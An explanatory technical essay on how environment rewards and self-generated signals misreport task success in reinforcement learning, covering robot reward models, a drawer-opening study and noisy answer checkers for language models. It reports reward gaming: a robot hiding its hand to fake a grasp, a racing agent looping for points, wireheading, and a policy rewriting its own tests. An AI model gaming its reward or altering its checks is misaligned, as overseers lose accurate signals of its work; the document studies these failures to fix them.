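# What environment-supplied rewards and self-generated signals each misreport, and whether combining them helps

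## Reward, self-generated signals, and what it means to misreport

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Engineers use it to teach robots to walk and grasp, and to train language models to solve mathematics problems and write code. The reward can come from outside the program, as when a camera-based score rates a robot's work or an answer checker compares a solution with a key. It can also come from the program's own state, for example from how new an observation was, how badly the program predicted it, how confident the program was in an answer, or how often its separate attempts agreed. Researchers usually call the first kind extrinsic reward and the second intrinsic reward, terms from the psychology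 of motivation.

Environment-supplied rewards and self-generated signals can both be wrong about how well a task went. A reward based on a camera image can miss a plate that lies broken under the table, and a curiosity score can rise because the plate broke. Many systems combine the two, and one argument for this is that each might catch failures the other misses. Whether it does depends on which failures each one misses, and working that out requires fairly exact definitions.

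### The loop

Suppose a household robot is told to clear a table. At each time step, its controller receives the state, which consists of a camera image, the robot's joint angles and its battery charge. The controller chooses an action, such as moving the gripper toward a cup, and the next step brings a new state and a reward. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write this sequence as S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂ and so on in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their reinforcement learning textbook. The policy is the rule that picks the actions, and is now usually a neural network. A rollout is one complete attempt at the task. The policy is trained to achieve a high total reward over the whole rollout, often with later rewards counted somewhat less, so a good policy may spend ten unrewarded steps fetching a tray.

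Someone has to decide what earns reward. The example robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter collects empty soda cans. It gains 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and it has to be rescued. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding the result and leaving the method open, because a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to do that and still lose the game. Similarly, if the table robot earns a point every time it lifts a plate, it can keep earning points by lifting the same plate all afternoon.

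This loop also describes a language model solving a mathematics problem. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) treats the problem as a single step, where the question is the state, the reasoning and answer are the action, and one reward follows. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the table robot were trained this way and four rollouts earned 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the rewarded rollout has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the rewarded rollout more likely and the others less likely.

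That calculation uses nothing else about the rollouts. If the robot earned its 1 by sweeping the plates onto the floor, out of the camera's view, training strengthens the sweeping. If all four rollouts earn 1, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether or not the table is clear. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty answer checking, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

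### True and observed reward

The sweeping robot received a reward of 1 for an outcome its owner would have scored 0. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give each of these two numbers its own symbol. A dot marks the true reward and a hat marks the observed one. Ṙ(s) is how good state s is by the designer's intention, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent never has access to it. R̂(s) is the number the agent receives. A corruption function C connects them:

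R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The subscript means that C_s, the connection between true and observed reward, can differ from state to state. In a healthy state, the observed reward equals the true one. The main example is a house robot that steps into the shower, where water short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, C_s turns every true reward into 1, the maximum, so a robot that learns from the sensor reading learns to stand in the shower.

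The same notation covers cases in which no part is broken. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing game in which a trained agent circled a small lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets, and collected a high score but lost every race. In this case, C raises the observed reward on the loop and leaves it unchanged elsewhere. Another of their examples is "wireheading", in which an agent takes control of its reward channel and sets its own reward.

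Because C depends on the state, the state has to include the condition of the instruments. "Table clear, lens clean" and "table clear, lens smeared" are different states if the score differs between them. Everitt and colleagues point out that all of their examples violate the assumption that true and observed reward are always close, since a corrupt state can have a high observed reward and a true reward near zero. More data of the same sort does not help either. Averaging over many trials removes noise around the right value, but a thousand visits to the shower give a thousand readings of 1. Everitt and colleagues prove that no agent can be sure of doing well without some restriction on C, so that restriction has to come from elsewhere.

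The designer decides what the true reward is. Plates on the floor count as success if "clear the table" means a bare surface, but not if it means intact crockery in the dishwasher. Gupta and Joshi note that designers face an equivalent choice with language models. A correct answer reached through invalid steps deserves its reward if the designer cares only about the final answer, but if the designer wants valid reasoning, rewarding it is a checker error.

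### Where the number comes from

A signal that arises inside the robot's body can still come from the agent's environment, so location in the body does not separate the two kinds of signal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts the robot's motors, linkages and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. Reward also belongs to the environment, even when a chip inside the robot computes it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) describes the agent as the one component of an animal or robot that handles reward-based learning. The "critic" that issues the reward signal is therefore outside the agent, even though it is part of the animal's nervous system.

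Extrinsic and intrinsic rewards are hard to separate in animals. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues observe that all of an animal's reward signals originate inside the animal. Food is the standard example of extrinsic reward, yet it rewards a hungry rat more than a full one, so its effect depends on an internal state. The standard example of intrinsic motivation is monkeys working for hours on a mechanical puzzle with no prize, but they are responding in part to properties of the puzzle. Singh and colleagues searched for the reward functions that gave simulated agents the highest fitness, and the best functions could produce both kinds of motivation. They concluded that no hard and fast computational feature separates the two, and that they lie on a continuum of how directly the rewarded behavior serves fitness.

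To trace errors, it is enough to ask which inputs produce the signal and what would change it. An environment-supplied signal is feedback computed outside the policy from the outcomes of its actions. A self-generated signal is feedback computed from the agent's own predictions, memory or output probabilities. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, similarly defines an activity as intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, regardless of their meaning, while extrinsic reward comes from a static function of the environment. The word "static" suggests a practical test, which is to score the same outcome early and late in training. If the score changes because the agent has changed, at least part of the signal is self-generated.

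A reward model is a trained network that scores outcomes in place of a human or a measurement. Suppose one scores images from the table robot's own camera. Once trained, it gives the same image the same score however the policy changes, so the signal is environment-supplied. But the policy aims the camera, so it controls the evidence, though not the scoring. The policy and the reward model also share that camera, so a smear on the lens can mislead both. Designers can at least keep the agent's opinion out of the evidence. Yang and colleagues describe ZeroGUI, a system for training agents that operate computers, whose reward estimator reads screenshots of the agent's work but not the agent's written claim to have succeeded.

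A majority vote is a self-generated signal, even when a program outside the policy counts the votes, because every vote comes from the policy. For example, the model might answer a question sixteen times, and the program rewards each answer that matches the most common one. The answer "12" can earn 1 early in training and 0 a week later because the other fifteen answers changed, even though the correct answer did not. Yang and colleagues class agreement among samples as "model-derived" for the same reason, since they sort rewards by the evidence used during scoring, regardless of who built the scoring system.

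With a proof checker, the policy again supplies all the text. In the proof language Lean, a model writes a formal proof, and a small core program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. The model's confidence or agreement cannot change the verdict, so the signal counts as environment-supplied although no physical world is involved. As Gupta and Joshi stress, the kernel certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem. If the model also translates the question into Lean, it influences the specification, though still not the checking.

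The hardest signal to classify is the prediction error of a world model, the part of an agent that predicts the next observation from the past and the chosen action. The world model learns from environment data, and its error is the distance between its prediction and a real camera image, so the signal comes partly from outside the agent. But the error is large the first time the robot watches a napkin unfold and small the hundredth time, even though the napkin has not changed. Prediction error therefore fails the test of the static function and counts here as self-generated. Sutton and Barto's rule would still place it outside the agent, because the policy cannot set it arbitrarily. It is also as exposed to a faulty camera as the reward model is.

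All of these verdicts depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nearly every agent has several reasonable boundaries. One of their examples, from the physicist Niels Bohr, is a person with a stick, which may count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. Jiang (2019) shows in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* that many learning algorithms behave identically wherever the boundary lies, but the values that theory assigns to actions change with it, and so can the truth of the assumptions behind a proof. Moving the boundary could also change whether a signal is labelled "environment-supplied" or "self-generated", but it would not change which things can alter the signal's value, and those determine whether two signals fail together.

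### Physical failures and informational failures

A physical failure is a fault in the equipment or in its contact with the world. An informational failure can occur even when the equipment works, because the reward or self-generated signal lacks necessary information or measures something other than the task.

| Failure | Kind | At the table |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stuck sensor | Physical | The touch sensor reads "holding" while the gripper is empty |
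| Noisy sensor | Physical | Distance readings for a motionless cup jump about by a centimeter |
| Biased sensor | Physical | The scale in the tray adds 200 grams to every load |
| Slipping wheel | Physical | The wheel turns on a wet floor and the robot stays where it is |
| Blocked view | Physical | The robot's arm hides the last plate from the camera |
| Missing evidence | Informational | No sensor covers the floor under the table |
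| Wrong specification | Informational | The reward counts items off the table, and the floor qualifies |
| Irreducible noise | Informational | No amount of data predicts how a curtain by the window will flutter |
| Altered channel | Informational | The robot turns the camera to a bare wall, or overwrites the stored score |

The two kinds of error overlap. A blocked view causes missing evidence for as long as the arm is in the way, and the shower is a plumbing accident that affects learning as an altered channel would. A wheel can slip without any part being broken. The counter on the axle records the turns correctly, but the conversion from turns to distance is wrong. A noisy sensor and irreducible noise can produce identical readings, but a better sensor or an average over several readings helps only with sensor noise and does not make the curtain predictable. The distinction is worth keeping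 because physical faults call for repair or a second instrument, while even perfect instruments would not correct a wrong specification.

Gupta and Joshi locate errors in the checking of language models' output at four points: in wrong or incomplete reference answers, in the extraction of the answer and the checker's settings, in the checker or test suite itself, and in access that lets the policy alter the checker or its surroundings. A program that compares strings and rejects "0.5" because the key has "1/2" resembles a biased sensor, since it errs the same way every time, while a policy that rewrites its own tests has altered the channel that delivers the reward.

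### Kinds of error

Whatever its cause, a failure matters to learning through the errors it puts into the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, a false positive is a bad outcome that earns 1, and a false negative is a good outcome that earns 0. Write ρ⁺ for the probability that a bad outcome earns 1 and ρ⁻ for the probability that a good outcome earns 0. If the errors depend on nothing except whether the outcome was good, the average observed reward is

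E[r̂ | ṙ] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) ṙ

Suppose the table robot's score wrongly accepts 10 percent of failures and wrongly rejects 20 percent of successes. A failure then receives 0.1 on average and a success 0.8. Comparing scores within a group removes the constant 0.1, and the remaining gap of 0.7 still favors success, though less strongly than the gap of 1 from an error-free score. If the gap were zero, the reward would carry no information about the task, and if it were negative, the reward would favor failure.

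That formula assumes random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) defines this as error that is independent of both the question and the answer once the true reward is fixed. Its rates stay constant during training because no behavior can raise them. A systematic error depends on some property of the question or the answer, such as a keyword or a format, and its rates can change as the policy learns to trigger or avoid it. For example, a score might reject a clear table whenever the robot's cleaning cloth is on it. This systematic error is fairly harmless, since the robot can learn to remove the cloth. But if the score rejects every table that had a glass on it at the start, the robot has no reason to learn to clear glasses.

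A systematic false positive is dangerous when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it, which Gupta and Joshi call an exploitable error. Suppose that in two of every hundred early rollouts the robot happens to leave its tray between the camera and the table, and the score comes back as "clear". This error is rarer than the 10 percent of random false positives above, but training can amplify it. When a rollout with the badly placed tray is grouped with three rollouts correctly scored as failures, it gets an advantage of +1.73, so the next batch contains more badly placed trays, and eventually almost every rollout may contain one. This can happen without the robot planning to deceive anyone or having access to the scoring software. In the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, performance could collapse completely even when the initial false-positive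 rate was very low. An error whose trigger the policy never happens to produce may stay harmless throughout training, so it is hard to judge the danger by testing the checker beforehand.

These terms apply only loosely to self-generated signals, because most of those signals are graded and are not meant to report success. When the robot drops a plate that its world model expected to stay in the gripper, the prediction error is large and correctly measures surprise. It becomes a misreport only when training uses it as a reward, because the policy then gets more reward for smashing a plate than for carrying it safely to the sink. That high reward for a bad outcome is a false positive, and it is exploitable if the robot can smash plates in ways its world model is slow to learn.

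## Robot rewards read from cameras and sensors

A training run in 2017 produced much the same error as the invented example of the tray that hid the table from the camera. OpenAI's *learning from human preferences* describes a robot meant to grasp objects. From time to time, a person watched two short clips of its behavior and chose the one closer to the goal, and the training algorithm inferred a reward from these choices. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to grasp the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, traces the error to the single camera angle from which people judged the clips. One flat image shows little depth, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it.

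The judges lacked evidence about depth, even though they knew what a grasp was and the camera worked. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to estimate.

### Success classifiers and visual reward models

Trained networks now do much of this judging. The simplest kind is a success classifier, which takes camera images and outputs the probability that one task is finished. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) trained one for each of four assembly tasks, such as pushing a memory module into its slot on a computer's mainboard. The robot received a reward of 1 when the classifier's output on the wrist-camera images exceeded 0.85, and 0 otherwise. Each classifier was trained on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures included near misses, such as half-inserted parts, crooked parts and contact with the wrong slot, because a classifier trained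 without near misses may accept them. With 20 demonstrations per task and human corrections during training, the robots reached success rates of 98 to 100 percent. However, every new task needs new images and a new classifier.

A visual reward model is meant to avoid that work. It scores how well a video shows a written instruction being carried out, whatever the task. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, built one from Qwen3-VL, an existing model that processes images and text, using more than a million videos that cover 21 kinds of robot. For each frame, Robometer estimates progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability of success. In videos of experts, the training target for progress rises evenly from the first frame to the last. Failed attempts have no such natural scale, so Robometer was also trained to pick the better of two videos. Some pairs were artificial. In one type,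 part of an expert's video ran backwards, so progress appeared to be undone. In another, one video showed a different task from the one in the instruction, and its target progress was zero.

RoboReward, which also builds on Qwen3-VL, gives a score from 1 to 5. According to *RoboReward* (2026), the model's larger version was the most accurate of 22 models on a benchmark of real robot videos with human-checked labels. Even small reward mistakes can meaningfully affect what a policy learns, according to the same paper.

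### What the images leave out

Cameras miss some information about a robot's work. Liang and colleagues note that Robometer has no direct access to contact forces, grasp stability or how much a material gives, among other things. A cup held by its rim, for example, can look secure and earn a good score until it slips. Force sensing would supply some of the missing information, but it can be ambiguous too. The robot used by Johannsmeier and Narang estimates external forces from its joint torques. This estimate cannot distinguish a person's push from contact with the workpiece, and joint friction biases it.

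Rewards read from camera frames can also miss brief events. In the drawer experiments below, Robometer received eight frames from an attempt of 300 simulator steps, about one every 43 steps. If an event begins and ends between two frames and leaves no visible change, the frames don't show it.

Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, studied how such gaps affect learning. SOLE-R1 is a reward model that reasons briefly in writing about what has changed in the video before it estimates progress. The researchers used it as the only reward for robots that started with random movements, and compared it with other reward models and with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. For every task, they compared the progress the reward model reported with the robot's true progress, which let them distinguish two kinds of failure. If reported progress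 is high and true progress is low, the policy is exploiting a false positive. If both are low, the reward model correctly gives low scores, but those scores are too flat or noisy to help the policy improve.

GPT-5 and the Gemini models failed mostly in the first way, and SOLE-R1 mostly in the second. The researchers also sorted failures by hand, using 100 rollouts across all methods, so the shares are rough:

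| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Could not settle an object's state from an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Gave credit for an arrangement that resembled success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported success that the images contradicted | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

A blocked view could make the reward too high or too low. When the gripper hid an object, the general-purpose models sometimes counted this as lifting, the same error as in 2017 but with a machine judging instead of a person. SOLE-R1 tended to give a low score when it was unclear whether the robot had grasped the object. This protects against exploitation, but it also withholds reward for near misses that the robot needs to build on. Similarly, if a latch springs open between two queries to the model, the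 robot gets no credit for opening it.

The more cautious reward model, SOLE-R1, gave better results in these experiments. Robots trained on its scores reached at least 50 percent success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 for robots trained on GPT-5's. The training data seems to matter a good deal. When Schroeder and colleagues left out videos of real failed attempts, the reward model became easier to exploit. When they left out the written reasoning, more of the failures came from weak rewards.

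### The wrong drawer

A robot can also earn reward for a wrong action that is in full view, because the reward model does not register which object the instruction named. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward often gave the maximum score to a robot that had picked up the wrong object. The maximum score marked the task as finished, so the training system ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake. Training with RoboReward raised a policy's success rate from 20 percent to 55 percent, while training with Robometer raised it from 20 percent to 85 percent, in 20 test trials each.

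*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then found the same type of error in Robometer and showed that it can grow while the robot gets better at its task. In the main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimeters open. It is a "wrong-object failure" if it doesn't succeed and the robot pulls the upper drawer out more than 20 millimeters further. The simulator records every drawer's position, so the researchers could count these outcomes without a reward model.

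Five runs trained a policy on Robometer's score, and five trained the same starting policy on a control reward, the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Each run had 40 rounds of 126 attempts. At the start, the policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Robometer training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. The control raised the success rate by 13.9 points and changed the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6, which is within the margin of error. Since only the reward differed, it caused the difference in results. The success rate alone would have made the Robometer runs look like they were going well, because it doesn't show the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

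Three runs with the larger RoboReward model gave a similar result: success rose 5.9 points and wrong-object failures rose 11.6. Three runs with Robometer's published training recipe did too. That recipe combines Robometer's progress estimates with a rule that ends the attempt once its estimated probability of success passes 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, the estimate passed 0.6 in 73 percent of successes and 89 percent of wrong-object failures.

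The researchers then ran the simulation-trained policies on a physical Franka arm, in front of a matching cabinet and without further training. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent after Robometer training and 10.0 percent after control training. Success rose from 10.8 percent to 17.5 percent with Robometer and 20.0 percent with the control. The 14.2-point difference in wrong-drawer failures between the two rewards has a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 25 points, so it is fairly clear that Robometer training led to more of these failures, but uncertain how many more.

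### Why the accuracy check passed

Before using a reward model, engineers usually check that it separates successes from failures. A common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850 overall, but 0.539, close to chance, when successes were compared only with wrong-object failures.

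The overall figure hides this because it is an average weighted by how common each type of failure is. Of the 512 test attempts, 88 were successes, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 were other failures, most of which made little progress. Wrong-object failures were therefore only 17 percent of all failures. Against the other 83 percent, Robometer's AUROC was 0.914, and

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850.

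In most of an unskilled policy's attempts, the robot achieves nothing, so a reward model tested on those attempts can get a good overall score by recognizing failure.

Luo and colleagues tested whether Robometer used the drawer's name by scoring the same videos again with a changed instruction. Under "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell close to zero. Under "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged 0.75, while those that opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. Robometer evidently distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but did not connect the words "top" and "middle" to the right drawers. RoboReward also scored the middle drawer higher than the top one, but by a smaller margin.

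Robometer's training may explain this. Its mismatched examples pair an instruction with a video of another task from a huge collection, and a model can reject most of these pairs by detecting the wrong action or scene. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Johannsmeier and Narang's classifiers were trained on examples of this type, in which contact occurred at the wrong memory slot.

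### How training multiplies a failure

Wrong-object failures increased even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes on average, 0.61 against 0.64. This happened because training does not compare them only with successes.

Training methods often penalize a policy for moving too far from where it started. Let π₀(τ) be the probability that the starting policy produces rollout τ, π(τ) the probability under the new policy, and r(τ) the rollout's reward. A standard objective is

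J(π) = Σ π(τ) r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the policy has not changed and grows as it moves away. The number β sets the price of moving. To find the best policy, take the derivative with respect to each π(τ), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities adding up to 1, and set it to zero:

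r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − β − λ = 0.

The terms β and λ are the same for every rollout, so log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] equals r(τ)/β plus a constant. Therefore

π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. The best policy takes the rollouts that the starting policy already produced and multiplies the probability of each by exp(r/β).

Here is an invented case with β = 0.5, in which all rollouts with the same outcome get the same score:

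| Outcome | Share before | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Share × weight | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The products add up to Z ≈ 2.50, and dividing each by 2.50 gives the last column. The share for success doubles, and the share for the wrong drawer nearly doubles despite its lower score. Both grow at the expense of the attempts that achieved nothing. An outcome's share grows if its weight is above 2.50, which means a score above about 0.46, and the wrong drawer scores well above that. If the reward model had given the wrong drawer 0.20 like the other failures, its share would have fallen to 10 percent and success would have reached 40 percent.

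When β is large, the policy changes only a little, and an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all rollouts. In the real experiment, the overall average was 0.32, about half the score of a wrong-object failure.

The formula describes an optimum that real training only approximates. Luo and colleagues used it to reweight the starting policy's 512 attempts, choosing β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. This predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. The actual increases averaged 10.0 and 10.2 points over eight training runs, including three repetitions. The second prediction may have been too low because training also creates new behavior, while reweighting can only redistribute behavior the policy already had.

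Stronger optimization can do worse damage because the highest scores increasingly dominate as β shrinks. In a second drawer setup, whose starting policy had some training on these reward models, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts opened the wrong drawer. Two GRPO runs, in which a simple selector chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for that policy, ended with the wrong drawer opened in 54 and 53 of 64 attempts. Successes fell from 12 and 10 to 4 in each run. An engineer can at least notice this problem from the falling success rate, but the milder case gives no such warning.

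### A prediction made before training

An explanation fitted to known results is weak evidence, so Luo and colleagues also made predictions in advance on a different task. A robot has to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chooses a cube mostly by its position, so if the two cubes trade places, it tends to stack the other one. Here, a wrong-object failure means stacking the decoy instead of the target, so the relevant comparison is between the scores for those two outcomes, and the average over all attempts no longer matters.

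Robometer happened to give higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. With an almost identical red decoy in that position, decoy stacks averaged 0.67 and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training would increase the error. They predicted no increase when the cubes were swapped, or when the target stayed in the first position but the decoy was sometimes blue. In that last arrangement, Robometer scored blue decoys much lower and the policy chose the same position whether the decoy was red or blue, so on balance the scores favored the target's position.

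All three predictions held. In the first arrangement, training on Robometer's reward raised wrong-object stacks from 20 to 69 percent of attempts, while training on true success eliminated them. In the other two, training on Robometer's reward cut them from 18 percent to zero. The reward model, task and training method were the same and only the cubes' positions differed, so these opposite results could not have been predicted from a single accuracy figure for the reward model.

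This suggests testing any reward model by running the starting policy, labeling the outcomes, and checking whether any type of failure scores higher than the attempts it would replace. The test gave the right answer in all nine main studies, and in seven the researchers made the prediction before training. It needs 120 to 512 labeled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in one training run. However, it can catch only failures that someone has thought to label and that the starting policy produces. The nine studies also cover only two simulated tasks.

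### Repairs

In the second drawer setup, Luo and colleagues trained a small success classifier on outcomes labeled by the simulator and multiplied its output by Robometer's score. Success rose by 15.5 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and wrong-object failures did not increase. But the classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so the benefit came from the classifier's better information, and combining it with Robometer added nothing measurable.

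Combining Robometer with RoboReward would probably have helped even less. In the first setup, RoboReward gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 for all attempts, so averaging the two models' scores would still have rated wrong-drawer attempts well above the typical attempt.

The other repair needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, the researchers copied the recorded states, returned every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, and rendered the frames again for the same Robometer to score. If the robot had pulled the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position and the middle one still closed. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while scores for successes stayed near 0.6.

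Training on these scores raised success in the drawer task by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of trials. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19 to 82 percent. Rendering the frames a second time without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. Training on a simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than a millimeter, reduced successes from 88 to 25. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, it had nudged another drawer by more than that.

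Re-rendering requires a simulator that can restore any past state, so it can fix training in simulation but not on a physical robot. It also removes evidence of what the robot did to other objects from the frames that Robometer scores. The share of attempts that pulled the upper drawer, including successful ones, still rose by 4.7 points, much as it did under the true-completion reward, which also ignores the other drawers. Similarly, a robot that knocked over a glass while opening the correct drawer would lose no reward, because the glass would be upright in the scored frames.

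## Rewards from answer checkers and program tests

A program can read all of a language model's solution to a mathematics problem, whereas a robot's camera can miss part of an attempt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier gives each answer 1 or 0, and GRPO or a similar method reinforces the answers that score above their group's average. The verifier can be a program that compares the final answer with a key, a set of tests that runs the model's code, or another language model that acts as a judge. All three make mistakes, and they tend to err in different directions.

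### Which way each checker errs

When programs that match answers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, they are right at least 99 percent of the time, but they accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct answers on average. On general science questions, that share falls to between 35 and 58 percent. One audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5 percent were correct.

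A checker's settings can greatly affect how many correct answers it accepts. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the same rewritten answers, all of them equivalent to the key. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or larger.

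Program tests mostly err by accepting wrong code, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent. The original tests of MBPP, a similar set, accepted 15.3 percent of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extended suite had wrongly rejected the rest. Tests written by language models can also be too strict. In one audit, 61.9 percent of them were defective and rejected the reference solution.

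Model judges tend to accept wrong answers more often than they reject correct ones. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems, one judge accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of correct ones. A rule checker on the same benchmark accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi take both pairs of rates from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025). Some judges also accept short generic strings with no content, which raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o, both older models. AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for math, was an exception to this leniency, accepting only 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejecting 39.2 percent of correct ones.

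### How much of the signal gets through

A single number can compare verifiers that err in different directions: the gap between the average rewards of correct and wrong answers. With a false-positive rate ρ⁺ and a false-negative rate ρ⁻, that gap is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Statisticians call J Youden's index. It is 1 for an error-free verifier and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers equally often.

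Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects training with GRPO. Suppose that a share p of the model's answers to a question are wrong. The average reward is then

q = (1 − p)(1 − ρ⁻) + pρ⁺ = 1 − ρ⁻ − Jp.

Subtracting q puts correct answers Jp above the average and wrong answers J(1 − p) below it. GRPO divides both by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), so the average advantages of correct and wrong answers differ by

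Jp/σ + J(1 − p)/σ = J/σ.

Here are the values for the two MATH-500 verifiers on a question that the model answers correctly half the time:

| Verifier | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects correct answers | J | J/σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Error-free | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.00 |
| Rule checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 | 1.80 |
| Model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 | 1.02 |

The judge therefore pushes the model toward correct answers about half as hard as an error-free verifier would. In the simplest version of Rad and colleagues' model, the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

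dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. As long as the model gives some correct and some wrong answers, every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above 0, wrong answers die out. If it is 0, nothing changes systematically, and if it is below 0, wrong answers take over. A smaller positive J only slows learning, so a verifier with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many training steps as an error-free one. Rad and colleagues summarize this as "rate, not fate".

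To test the predictions, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the pass-or-fail results of the program tests. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | Accepts wrong programs | Rejects correct programs | Solved after training |
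| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The direction of learning changed at J = 0, as predicted. The two verifiers with J = 0.3 gave different results, and Rad and colleagues conclude that false positives are the more harmful error. But their formula suggests that this depends on the stage of training. On a question that the model gets right 13 percent of the time, J/σ is 1.55 for the verifier that makes only false negatives and 0.68 for the one that makes only false positives. Once the model is right 90 percent of the time, the values are 0.68 and 1.76, so false negatives become the more harmful error, but these runs ended long before that point.

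They also ended too early to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested this by sampling more answers per question, using two smaller Qwen2.5 models and school arithmetic problems. The accuracy gap persisted even with much more computation. The prediction also changes when training penalizes moving away from the starting policy. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, training then stops where the penalty balances the reward, and a smaller J leaves more wrong answers at that point.

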